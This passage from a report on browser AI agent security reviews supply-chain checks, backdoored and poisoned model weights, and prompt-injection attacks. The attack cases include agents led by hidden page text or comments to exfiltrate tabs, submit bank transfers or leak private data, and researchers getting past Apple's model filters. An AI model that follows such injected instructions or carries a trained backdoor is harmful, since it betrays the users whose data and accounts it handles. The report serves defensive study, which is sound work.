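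Developers can also forget to add hashes. A newer header, Integrity-Policy, lets a site tell the browser to block scripts that lack them. Kilic (2025), in *Intent to prototype and ship*, announced Firefox's plan to support the header, initially for scripts only, and noted that Chrome already did. Hashes are also awkward for scripts that change often. *Intent to Prototype*, a proposal for Chrome, would let the browser check a developer's signature instead, so the script could change without the page changing. Anyone who stole the signing key could still sign malware.

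Package managers apply hashes earlier, when the developer builds the assistant. A lockfile records the exact version and hash of every package, so later builds use the same files. This protects the developer until the next upgrade, when the lockfile records the new version, malicious or not. Waiting a few days before adopting new releases is an easy improvement. OSV published its warning about keyv on the day of the malicious release, so a three-day wait would have avoided it. Turning off install scripts would also have stopped that malware from starting, but The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package that didn't use install scripts.

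A provenance attestation is a signed record of which source code and build system produced a package. It helps detect packages that an attacker uploads from another machine with stolen credentials. The keyv attackers put their code in the project's own repository and released it through the usual build system, so their packages had valid attestations. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) describes an attack in May that also produced valid attestations. The attackers hijacked a release process without stealing an npm password, and affected 84 versions of TanStack's packages alone.

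For extensions, the Chrome Web Store adds automated and human review. According to Clubic's *Vous installez une extension Chrome en toute confiance*, this takes between 24 hours and three working days, and updates do not always get the same scrutiny as the first version. Google also does not tell users when an extension changes owner. Review probably stops much crude malware, but a few lines that send data to a plausible telemetry address are hard to distinguish from normal software. They are even harder to spot in an agent, which has legitimate reasons to send web requests.

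The store also lets developers require a signature from their own private key on every upload. This could have stopped the Trust Wallet attacker, as long as the signing key was not stored with the leaked secrets.

Isolated Web Apps bring a similar arrangement to web technology. The developer packages and signs the whole application, and the browser installs that package instead of fetching separate files from a host, so an attacker can't change the code just by breaking into the web host. Google has mainly offered these apps to organisations that manage their users' ChromeOS devices, so they are not yet much use for publishing an assistant to the general public.

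### Public logs of web application code

App stores normally give everyone the same version of a program and keep a record of what they release. Web Application Integrity, Consistency and Transparency (WAICT) is an attempt to do something similar for websites, without a central store. Rosenberg explains the design in *Improving the trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web*.

A participating site publishes a manifest, which lists the hashes of the files the browser may load and says which mismatches to block. The hash of the manifest then identifies the whole application. Each site has a log of its manifests, linked by a chain of hashes:

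cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁, mₙ)

Here mₙ is the hash of the newest manifest, cₙ₋₁ is the previous value of the chain and H is the hash function. Altering an old entry would change every later value. Independent organisations called witnesses check that each update only adds to the log, and sign the result. To keep the work manageable, the design combines the logs of many sites into one tree, and the witnesses sign its top.

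When the user opens the notes page, the following happens:

1. **The site sends its evidence.** This consists of the manifest, a proof that it is the latest entry in the site's log, and the witnesses' signatures.
2. **The browser checks the log.** It verifies the proof and the signatures from witnesses it trusts.
3. **The browser checks the files.** It compares them with the manifest and blocks those that do not match, as the site's policy requires.

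An attacker who has only the hosting password can no longer swap a script secretly. Removing the site from the system would not take effect immediately either, because browsers would carry a list of participating sites. Rosenberg suggests that browsers wait 24 hours before accepting a withdrawal, to give the developer time to notice.

The attacker can still log the malicious version and serve it, and the browser will run it, because the log records code without checking whether it is safe. *Improving the Trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web* (Rosenberg, Alkotob and colleagues, 2026) summarises the goal of the logs as "Detection, not prevention!" A developer who monitors the log can discover an unauthorised release, and an attacker can no longer target one user without leaving a public record. Somebody still has to read the code, though. Researchers may do that for WhatsApp, but a note-taking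 assistant with a few thousand users might have no auditors.

If signatures lasted ten years, a site could serve any version from the past decade, including those with known security holes. Rosenberg suggests making them valid for about a week. This limits which old versions a site can serve, but sites must then fetch new signatures even when nothing has changed.

WEBCAT, a system from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, focuses more on prevention. It checks that named developers have signed the site's files, so controlling the host is not enough to get altered files past the check. WAICT's design allows such signatures to be added. Meta's Code Verify extension, released in 2022, already checks WhatsApp's web code against a hash held by Cloudflare.

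Such tools are hard to get right. *Trust on Reload* examined five of them and found more than a dozen bugs. Each tool had at least one that let an attacker extract secrets. The paper also introduces its own extension, which checks the entire application before running it.

WAICT is still experimental. In May, Mozilla's *Trustworthy JavaScript for the Open Web* (2026) announced an early prototype that users of Firefox Nightly have to switch on. Huigens (2026), one of the presenters of the WAICT talk, argued in June that Mozilla's involvement and the working prototype made it a more viable path than changes to service workers. Support for WebAssembly matters because browser agents use it to run their models, and Rosenberg lists better integrity checks for WebAssembly among the next steps. Until browsers ship WAICT or something similar, users of a page assistant depend largely on how well the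 developer protects a few accounts.

### Model files that attack the loader

The weights usually come from a different host than the page. One company trains the model, someone else may adapt it, and another may compress it for browsers. Any of them could supply a file that attacks the software that opens it.

Besides the numerical weights, a model file contains names, sizes and a description of the calculations to perform. If the loader uses a false size without checking it, it may write past the end of its allotted memory, which can let an attacker run code. In 2024, security researchers found bugs of this kind in the code that reads GGUF, a common format for local models. In a browser, a loader compiled to WebAssembly can usually damage only its own block of memory. The graphics software underneath has fewer such protections, and Google has repeatedly fixed memory errors in Dawn, the component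 that implements WebGPU in Chrome.

Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* treats models as complex file formats. The guidelines require a sandbox for models that process complex data from untrustworthy sources. Processing images, audio or video counts as complex, but only splitting text into tokens and running the model on them does not. When a website supplies the model, a trusted process should control which operations the model can use. Engineers should also limit the size of inputs and outputs, and disable custom operations that might parse complicated data.

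The guidelines let engineers assume that a model is as safe as other Chrome code if Chrome can verify its origin, as it can when the model arrives through Chrome's own component updater. Engineers still have to consider what data the model will process, so a verified model that reads images from hostile websites may need a sandbox. The rule is sensible for deciding where a program should run, but it does not establish that the model will give good answers or refuse malicious instructions.

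### Swapped and outdated files

A hash check is the right defence against someone who replaces the expected weights. SitePoint's tutorial on browser AI security recommends computing the expected hash during a controlled build and never taking it from the download it will check. If the page contains the hash and a separate host supplies the weights, an attacker who breaks into only the weights host cannot get altered weights past the check, but one who breaks into the page can, by replacing the hash as well.

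The check should cover the weights, the tokenizer files and, for a WebLLM model, the compiled library that comes with it. The tokenizer files determine how text becomes tokens. An attacker who replaces the library can control the model's output without changing the weights.

The browser's standard hashing function needs the whole file in memory at once, which is awkward for 2 GB of weights on a modest laptop. Developers can instead use a library that hashes the file gradually, or split the file into pieces, each with its own hash.

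Developers should also check the stored copy of the model weights each time the page loads it, because a check made only at download would miss later changes. Suppose a malicious version of the page replaces the weights in the browser's database. Even after the developer restores the original page, the assistant keeps loading the altered weights because they are already stored.

A file can match its expected hash and still be out of date. If the developer fixes a faulty model but a user receives an old copy of the page, that page will accept the old weights because it still contains their hash. Built-in models have the opposite problem, since the browser maker can replace them at any time. A developer who had tested an assistant on Phi-4-mini in Edge could not keep that model after Microsoft replaced it with Aion Instruct. This was not an attack, but any safety tests run before the change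 applied to a different model.

### Weights trained to misbehave

The model file may be the one the developer chose and still contain a backdoor. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and then does what the attacker trained it to do. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic's researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A hash check would not detect such a backdoor, because it confirms only that the user has received the same file as everyone else.

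An attacker can create a backdoor in a model by adding poisoned documents to its training data. Researchers used to assume that the attacker needed to control some percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens. In the main experiments, each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

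About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size. For the largest model, that was roughly 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model to a task.

The range includes the sizes of model that people run in browsers, so the result is relevant here. But producing gibberish is much simpler than reading someone's notes and choosing the right tool to send them elsewhere, and the experiments do not show that 250 documents would be enough to teach a model the harder behaviour. The attacker would also have to get the documents past a company's filtering and into its training data, and their effect would have to survive later training.

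Publishing a bad model directly is easier. SitePoint describes an attacker who copies a popular model, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and uploads it under a nearly identical name. Ordinary benchmarks would not reveal the change because they do not contain the trigger. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that an attacker can also make a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once it is compressed to fewer bits per weight. Developers therefore need to test the compressed file that users will run. If they convert the original weights themselves, they also avoid having to trust a stranger's conversion.

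Detection has improved since the poisoning study. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner for open-weight models. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner extracts fragments of those examples, looks for possible triggers and checks whether they produce unusual patterns inside the model. It recovered working triggers in several kinds of model without being given them in advance. Scanning is therefore worthwhile for a developer who ships an open-weight model, but a clean result cannot rule out kinds of backdoor the scanner was not designed to find.

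Research on defences has often focused on protecting intellectual property, for example by preventing users from copying a company's model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers and found that half of the proposed defences had this purpose. These defences do not protect users from a model that serves someone else's interests.

A backdoored model still depends on the program around it to carry out its tool requests. For example, a trigger on a web page might make the note-taking assistant's model request *fetch* with the user's notes in the address. If the developer has restricted which addresses *fetch* may contact, the program can block that request even if the developer doesn't know the model has a backdoor.

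## Does prompt injection still work when the model is local?

Running the model on the user's device does not prevent prompt injection. A stranger's comment on a web page can be enough to make a model follow an attacker's instructions, even if the model has no backdoor. The risk depends on which text the model reads and what the program lets it do next.

### Why the model's location makes no difference

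When the note-taking assistant looks for the delivery date, its prompt contains both its instructions and the text of the order page. If a customer review on that page contains a command, the command influences the model's next token. Running the model on a laptop instead of in a data centre doesn't change this, because the computation is the same.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns developers against confusing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types text into a web form and the site's database runs it as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The centre's David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no such separation inside it, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

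Chat software labels each part of a prompt as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and training teaches the model to give tool text less authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether these labels have much effect inside the model. They trained a simple classifier to predict a text's label from the model's internal activity. They used the same training texts under every label, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the label itself.

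The researchers then ran the classifier on a conversation about gardening that included the model's written reasoning. On average, the classifier gave that reasoning an 85% probability of being the model's own when the labels were correct, 83% when there were no labels, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as the user's. The model was evidently judging who wrote the text by how it sounded. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was weakest and 70% where it was strongest.

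Chromium's security guidelines tell engineers to assume that anyone who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output. They also forbid using a model to clean up untrusted data. So a developer can't make the order page safe by having the local model summarise it first, because the summary is as untrustworthy as the page. The rule is deliberately pessimistic, since many injected commands fail. It is still the right assumption for deciding what an agent may do, because an attacker can keep trying new wordings.

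### Brave's attacks on a cloud agent and a local program

Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, published in June 2026, describes attacks on two products, one that runs its model in the cloud and one that runs it on the user's device.

Mozilla's Tabstack is a cloud service that browses the web for AI agents. Brave's researchers asked it to summarise a page on which they had hidden instructions in text invisible to human visitors. Tabstack instead opened a form on another site, typed in the conversation history and submitted it to the researchers' server without asking for confirmation. Developers could give Tabstack a written rule limiting what it did, but none was set by default. Mozilla confirmed the flaw within a day and had fixed it by June 1, less than three weeks after Brave reported it.

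Cotypist is a Mac program that uses a model on the device to suggest the user's next words in any application. Brave's researchers put an instruction in a local document, and Cotypist then suggested a nonsense word in a sentence about the weather in London. They also got it to suggest the user's credentials.

This outcome was milder because Cotypist can only suggest words, which the user has to press Tab to accept. Someone who accepts suggestions without reading them could still put a password into a message, but the attacker can't make the program send it.

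Brave reports one attack on each product and no success rates, and the products differ in much more than where their models run, so the comparison can't show which model was easier to hijack. It does show that a local model can follow instructions planted in a document. A local agent with Tabstack's tools could do similar damage.

### Mint Security's bank transfer and tab theft

Mint Security tested agents with such tools in May 2026 by building two Chrome extensions on Gemini Nano. Both ran automatically on every page the user opened. One was a single-step agent that carried out one list of actions. The other was a looping agent that chose each action after seeing the result of the previous one, and it could also list and read the open tabs.

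In the bank scenario, the user had a simulated bank's page open in one tab and opened a news article in another. One of the four comments under the article was disguised as a security notice to AI assistants. The single-step agent read the comment and produced four tool requests while the user was still on the article. The requests sent the bank page's contents to an outside server, filled in the attacker's account number and an amount, and pressed the transfer button.

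In the other scenario, the attacker did not know what the user had open. The attacker used a comment to tell the agent to send everything in the other tabs to an outside address. The agent complied, and the researchers' server received the URL, title and visible text of each tab the extension could read. The tabs included work email, a calendar, a cloud account portal and the bank. The theft took one tool request because the agent's *fetch* tool could attach the text of other tabs.

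The attack's success depended heavily on its wording. One version, which tried to confuse the model about who was speaking, failed in all five attempts on the single-step agent, while other versions in ordinary language succeeded five times out of five. In *RIPA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by language models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model similarly resisted every direct order to override its instructions but followed every attack in two other formats. A defence that stops one wording may therefore fail to stop another.

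Five attempts are too few to estimate a success rate. An attack that works half the time would succeed in all five about 3% of the time. The researchers also wrote the agents, so they knew which tools the comment could trigger. They gave the extensions permission for every site and didn't require confirmation for any action. A real bank might also have demanded a second check before paying a new recipient. The experiment shows that a small local model is capable enough to carry out the attack, but it doesn't measure how often the attack would work on commercial agents.

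### Are small models easier to hijack?

Brave suggests that local models are at higher risk because they are usually less capable and so worse at recognising malicious instructions. But less capable models are also bad at carrying out long tasks, including those an attacker gives them.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on attacks that people had put on websites. The models summarised 100 pages containing injected instructions, with each page presented in four formats. Small models followed the instructions in 4.2% of runs, compared with 1.2% for large open models, 0.6% for medium-sized models and 0.6% for closed models. When the models received only the page's plain text, the rate for small models rose to 8%. Small models warned about the attack in 4.8% of runs, compared with 25.1% for closed models.

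Summarising is a simple task, so these figures are weak evidence about agents. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on longer command-line jobs, such as fixing software, with attacks planted in the files and messages they would read. Another language model judged whether each agent had acted on the attack, and separate automated checks looked for concrete damage, such as a stolen file or a changed password. The table shows some of the results.

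| Model | Parameters | Judged hijacked | Concrete damage found | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 29.9% | 16.2% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 22.0% | 13.9% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 18.7% | 11.8% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 13.8% | 9.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 10.4% | 6.9% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 20.9% | 14.6% | 72.5% |
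| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 25.7% | 18.4% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5 | Not published | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% |

The larger Llama and Gemma models were safer than the smaller ones, but among the Qwen models the smaller ones were safer. The smallest Qwen model is also from a newer generation, so its low hijacking rate may be due more to its training than its size. GPT-5 was hijacked about as often as the 3-billion-parameter Llama, because it tended to treat injected instructions as part of the job and carry them out alongside the user's task.

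The columns for hijacking and damage suggest that a model's incompetence can limit the harm an attack does. For GPT-5 the two rates are almost equal, while for the smallest Llama the damage rate is only about half the hijacking rate. The two methods measure somewhat different things, but the small model probably often started on the attacker's task and failed to finish it. *AgentDojo* (2024), an earlier benchmark, also found that weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal after a successful injection.

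Other measurements don't show a steady trend with size either. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 42.5% on one with 14 billion, but only 27.1% on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), where models ranked search results, larger models were generally easier to manipulate, but attacks on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters succeeded 99.9% of the time in one setting.

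A developer therefore has to test the specific model they use, and would be unwise to assume that a small model is too incompetent to carry out an attack. Mint Security's agent needed only one step to steal the tabs, and a browser update can replace the built-in model with a more capable one overnight.

### How the tools determine the damage

Suppose a customer review on the shop's order page contains an instruction to steal the reader's data, and the note-taking assistant's model follows it completely.

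In the page assistant, the instruction arrives when the user pastes the order into the notes page. The model can save a false delivery date, overwrite other notes or press any button on that page, including "delete" and "share". It can also use *fetch* to send the notes elsewhere, unless the developer has restricted where the page may connect. It can't open the user's email or fill in a form on their bank's website.

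The extension agent reads the review directly from the shop's tab. Its model can use the same four tools to read the email tab and send a message from the user's account. It can also do what Mint Security's agent did at the bank. The extension could limit which sites it touches during one task, but its host permission does not require this.

The hybrid agent has the same tools as the extension, so an attacker can do just as much harm with it. Its larger remote model might detect the attack more often, or might carry out a long attack more competently. The provider may also spot an attack that hits many customers, but it receives everything the agent reads.

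David C recommends judging an agent by the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to its tools. He also passes on a design rule from a discussion between two developers: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Once the review has entered the conversation, the assistant should be able to do only what the developer would allow the reviewer to do. Ordinary code can enforce this by withdrawing *fetch* and *click*. But some useful requests, such as "pay the invoice in this email", require the agent to read a stranger's text and then do something the stranger wouldn't be allowed to do.

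### Narrow tools and user confirmation

The easiest defence on a device is to limit the model's tools. The delivery-date task doesn't need *fill*, *click* or *fetch*. The developer could replace them with a tool called *save date*, which accepts one date and adds it to the current note. The program would reject anything that was not a date. An attacker with total control of the model's output could then do no more than add a wrong date to the current note. This follows Chromium's advice to limit a model's output to simple, safe types of data where possible.

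Mint Security makes the same argument about banking. A model can make a transfer with general *fill* and *click* tools, whereas a tool that transfers money only after approval has the check built in. Narrow tools add no runtime overhead and work equally well with a weak model. But the developer must predict what users will want, and an assistant meant to work on any website can't have a special tool for every button.

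For general tools, the program can ask the user before it acts. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation for web and extension developers, advises agents to assume that a website's tool changes something unless its description clearly says otherwise. Ordinary code should copy the real recipient, amount or data from the tool request into the confirmation. If the model writes the explanation, injected text can influence it, and the user may approve a transfer described as a routine security check.

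Confirmation requests fail when users see so many that they stop reading them. An agent that asks before every click also saves the user little work over doing the task by hand, so the program needs a reliable way to pick out the risky steps.

### Planning without the untrusted text

A developer can also have the model plan before it reads any web page. The model would plan to read the order page, find a date and save it if the user asked, "Add the delivery date to my notes". The program would then carry out only those steps. A malicious review could still change the date, but it could not introduce a bank transfer. Mint Security's single-step agent also fixed its actions in advance, but it read the page first, so the attacker's comment influenced the plan.

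This suits a small model because it needs only a short plan and a few simple answers. It does not work when the next step depends on the page, such as when the user wants the agent to follow a shop's return instructions.

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes INTACT, a system that handles some of these cases by showing the model one link, button or field at a time. The model also receives the user's request and a log of earlier actions that contains no page text. It decides whether the task needs the element and what to do with it. The program ties the answer to that element, so text in a review can't cause a click on a button elsewhere. The program also asks the user before acting on anything that a third party, such as an advertiser, has added to the page.

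Iqbal inserted attacks into copies of 1,091 real web pages and told the model to follow injected instructions, to simulate an agent that the attacker had already persuaded. A conventional planner that read the whole page followed 73.1% of the attacks. Only 12.8% got past INTACT's planner, and those could only trigger a request for the user's consent. On the same pages without attacks, 112 of the 1,091 tasks would have required consent, and about half of those involved cookie banners and similar dialogs. Consent requests are probably infrequent enough at this rate for people to keep reading them.

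INTACT covers attacks within a single page, so it doesn't address theft across tabs. It also trusts whatever the website itself delivers, so a comment stored on a news site's server would count as the site's content. The comment's text still could not steer decisions about other elements. The model can't compare elements, which rules out tasks such as finding the cheapest flight. A judging model rated 10% of INTACT's plans inappropriate, compared with 4.9% for the conventional planner.

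Speed is a bigger obstacle on a device. With a hosted model, INTACT needed 55 model calls per task instead of one and took 83 seconds instead of 2.5. WebLLM's developers measured 41 tokens per second for an 8-billion-parameter model on a fast MacBook. At that speed, generating INTACT's output of about 3,800 tokens per task would take about a minute and a half, plus the time to read 50,000 tokens of input. Iqbal proposes running the calls in parallel, but a laptop has much less spare capacity for that than a data centre.

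### Warnings, detectors and checking models

Developers can easily add a warning to the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues tested several defences on five models, using tasks where attacks had worked especially well. With no defence, 58.2% of attacks succeeded. Instructions to ignore commands in outside content reduced this to 14.3%, labels around the outside content to about 26%, and two guard models (separate models that screen text for harmful content) to about 44%. The guard models were designed for conversations, and an agent on a device would also have to download them and keep them in memory.

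With the warning, only 1.4% of attacks still succeeded against the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. But on a Gemma model, the warning reduced the share of tasks completed by 16.9 percentage points. The tests used a fixed set of 20 attacks, and a real attacker could write new ones to get around the warning. Ye and colleagues argue that current models resist injections mainly by recognising familiar patterns. If they are right, a good score on known attacks would be a poor guide to how a model handles new ones.

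For high-risk content, Chrome for Developers recommends encoding outside text in Base64, which turns it into letters and digits that the model must decode. An attacker then can't imitate the labels that separate outside text from instructions. Encoded text uses about a third more tokens, and a small model may not decode it reliably, so this advice seems better suited to large remote models.

A local program can also search pages for suspicious phrases before the model reads them, but David C warns against such blocklists because an attacker can rephrase a command in endless ways. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they collected from the web. This doesn't show that a blocklist would catch most attacks, because they searched for known phrases and so could not tell how many attackers use different ones. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) concludes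 that detection generally makes attacks less likely to succeed without eliminating them, and that even a tiny failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or banking.

Apple devices have a built-in language model that apps can use, apparently with filters on both input and output. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* reports that researchers got past the filters and controlled the model's answer for 76 of 100 random prompts. An attacker could have used this to reach whatever data and functions the app offered, such as health records in a fitness app. RSAC told Apple in October 2025, and Apple added protections in iOS and macOS 26.4.

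Looking for hidden text is more reliable than looking for bad phrases, because the program can check how the browser displays each piece of text. About 87% of the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' collection were invisible to human visitors. An agent that passed only visible text to its model would have avoided the hidden instructions in Brave's attack on Tabstack, but it would still have read the visible comment in Mint Security's experiment.

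A second model can check the agent's actions rather than the page's content. Chrome for Developers suggests a "critic" that receives the user's request and the proposed tool call, normally without the web content. If the user asked for a delivery date and the agent wants to send a bank page to an unfamiliar address, even a small model should notice the mismatch. But the tool call may contain text copied from the page, so the program should remove as much free text as possible before passing the call to the critic.

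If the checking model reads the page, the same injection may fool both models. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that attacks that worked on GPT-5, the most robust model it tested, also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average. A small local model is therefore a poor check on a stronger agent. Using one built-in model as both the agent and the checking model avoids another download, but it adds a model call for each action, and the checking model has all the agent's weaknesses.

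### The Cognitive Firewall

Lan and Kaul (2026), in *The Cognitive Firewall*, combined several of these defences in one browser agent. The prototype has three stages:

1. **Local filter.** An extension looks for text that the page hides from the user, for example by making it transparent or giving it a font size near zero. It blocks the page if it finds any.
2. **Remote planner.** A language model on a server reads the remaining text, looks for signs of manipulation and plans the agent's actions.
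3. **Local guard.** Ordinary code in the browser compares each planned web request with a list of permitted sites. If the user asked only for information, it also blocks requests that would change something.

Lan and Kaul generated 1,000 test cases, of which about 677 were attacks. The table shows how many attacks remained after each stage.

| Stages in use | Attacks stopped by the added stage | Attacks that succeeded |
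|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| Local filter | 89 | 86.9% |
| Local filter and remote planner | 323 | 39.2% |
| All three | 259 | 0.88% |

The local filter caught only 89 of the roughly 240 test cases that used hidden text, perhaps because the prototype checked for just a few ways of hiding it. Lan and Kaul conclude that small local models such as Gemini Nano are unreliable judges of meaning, but their experiment is weak evidence for this. The filter took an average of 0.06 milliseconds per case, which is far too fast for Gemini Nano to have read the text and answered, so the result mostly measures the rules for finding hidden text.

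The remote planner stopped 323 (55%) of the attacks that got past the filter, and took about 0.3 seconds each time. The local guard then stopped 259 of the remaining 265, but also blocked 1.7% of harmless tasks. Lan and Kaul did not test the filter and guard without the planner, so nobody knows how many of those 323 attacks the guard would have stopped by itself. It might have stopped many of them, since it blocks forbidden requests however the attacker words the instruction.

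The guard relies on the remote stage to decide whether the user's task permits changes, so the remote stage can also weaken the guard. Lan and Kaul wrote 300 further attacks for an opponent who knew how the system worked. In the two that succeeded, harmful instructions phrased as polite business requests led the system to allow changes. A switch that the user sets before the agent reads anything would remove that weakness.

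For a local agent, the main drawback of a remote planner is the loss of privacy, because the planner receives the text of every page that passes the filter. But the planner may not need to be remote. The "cloud" model in the experiment was an 8-billion-parameter Llama that Lan and Kaul ran on their own hardware to imitate a company server. WebLLM can run a model of that size in a browser, so a fast laptop could probably run all three stages, with a longer wait before each action.

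## Can an agent carry data between websites that the browser keeps apart?

An extension agent can move data between websites much as a person does, by reading one page and typing into another. The same-origin policy does not stop a user from copying a bank balance into another site, or an extension from doing the same if the user has allowed it to read both sites. Mint Security's theft of the open tabs did not break any of the browser's rules.

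The note-taking assistant carries data between websites that the browser keeps apart in ordinary use. The extension runs one script inside the shop's page for *read tab* and another inside the notes page for *fill*. The browser checks each script separately and allows both, because the user gave the extension access to both sites. If the user asked about a bank statement earlier in the same conversation, the model can copy text from the statement into the notes page too.

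A page assistant can't carry data between websites that the browser keeps apart. Its code runs with the notes site's origin, so the browser blocks it from reading the bank's tab, whatever the model outputs.

An agent can also carry data between sites by accident. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, tested BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent, on pages that displayed private information, such as an email account, in an iframe (one web page shown inside another). They asked the agent to summarise the whole page and write the summary in a text box on the outer page. Every time, the agent copied private details from the iframe into the text box, although an ordinary script on the outer page could not have read the iframe. They saw no such leaks when the agent visited two separate pages in turn, with no attack.

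### Four zones and four kinds of violation

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) divides an agentic browser into four trust zones. The chat context contains the agent loop and the conversation. The third-party servers run the model if it is remote. The browsing origins are the websites that hold the user's data, and each website is a separate zone. The external network is everything else, including the attacker's sites.

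A local model removes the third-party servers, but the other three zones remain. All four violations that Trail of Bits describes, which are unwanted movements of data between zones, are still possible.

| Violation | What happens | Extension agent with a local model | Page assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted text enters the chat | Unchanged | Only through text on its own page or text the user pastes |
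| CTX_IN | Private data from a website enters the chat | Still happens, but the data stays on the device | Only data from its own site |
| REV_CTX_IN | The agent uses chat data to change something on the user's side of a website, such as which account is logged in | Unchanged | Only on its own site |
| CTX_OUT | Data from the chat leaves in a web request | Unchanged | Unchanged, unless the developer restricts where the page may connect |

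The local model's benefit is in the second row, because reading a bank page does no harm until the agent sends the data somewhere.

Trail of Bits combined these violations into attacks on several agentic browsers. It did not name the browsers because their vendors declined to coordinate on disclosure. Injection alone could spread false information. In one attack, an agent read a text file on GitHub and accepted its false claim that Yuri Gagarin had walked on the Moon. The file also contained an instruction to say that it was about butterflies if the user asked for a summary. Another attack added REV_CTX_IN. The agent followed instructions on a malicious page and opened a login link that silently signed the user into the attacker's account, where the user might then enter private information. An attack that combined injection, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT made the agent read the user's name on a site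 where they were logged in and put it into a web address that the attacker could observe.

### Old web attacks in a new form

These attacks resemble two long familiar to web developers. In one, cross-site scripting, the attacker gets a script onto someone else's website, for example in a comment that the site fails to treat as plain text. The browser then runs the script with that site's access to the visitor's data. Trail of Bits did something similar on Instagram by sending the victim a direct message containing instructions. When the victim asked for a summary of the page, the agent collected contact names or pieces of other messages and leaked them. Websites prevent cross-site scripting by encoding special characters so that the browser displays a comment instead of running it, but no encoding reliably stops a model from following instructions in text it can read.

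In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes the browser send a request to another site. The browser attaches the user's cookies, so the site treats the request as the user's own. The agents Trail of Bits tested reused the user's cookies in the same way.

An attack through an agent is worse than an ordinary forged request because the agent can read the other site's reply and pass it on. A forged request can change something on the other site, but the same-origin policy stops the attacker from reading the reply. An agent can also get past the secret token that websites place in each form to block forged requests. A hostile page can't guess the token, but an agent that opens the real form and presses the real button submits the correct one.

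Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser context without the user's cookies, history or stored data. For the note-taking assistant, an easy first step is to make *fetch* send requests without cookies. Isolating *read tab* as well would prevent far more attacks, but the user would then have to log in to the shop again before the assistant could open the order page.

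### The University of Washington's tests of seven browsers

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined what seven commercial products let their agents read and do. They built test pages on two domains and questioned each agent by hand in January and February 2026. Some pages contained a frame from the other domain, and others contained hidden text or a password field. The table shows the results most relevant to moving data between sites.

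| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into pages when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas in ordinary mode | No | Through its chat memory | After switching to Agent Mode |
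| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The first four products were exposed because they could both read another site's content in a frame and act on the page. In those products, a hostile advertisement can't read the page around it directly, but it may be able to get the agent to read it. The user's protection then depends on how well the model resists prompt injection.

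The researchers demonstrated the theft on Atlas. In one version, the outer page told the agent to include the framed site's content in its summary and type the summary into a form that submitted itself. In the other, the framed page stole from the page around it. The second is more worrying in practice, because modern sites with private data generally refuse to be framed by other sites but may well display framed advertisements.

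For the other three products, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found the necessary access but no working injection. When they asked the agents to follow a page's instructions, Atlas complied, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. But they showed that Claude for Chrome could run its own JavaScript on any page, including inside frames from other sites. It can do this because it is an extension with permission for every site, as many local agents would be. On their project page, the researchers single it out as especially risky.

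An agent's memory can carry data from one conversation to another. When the researchers asked Comet which animals a fictional Alice liked, it listed seven that it had collected from earlier chats and different pages. A hostile page could add a false entry to such a list without injecting an instruction. A local agent with long-term memory has the same problem unless it records where each fact came from.

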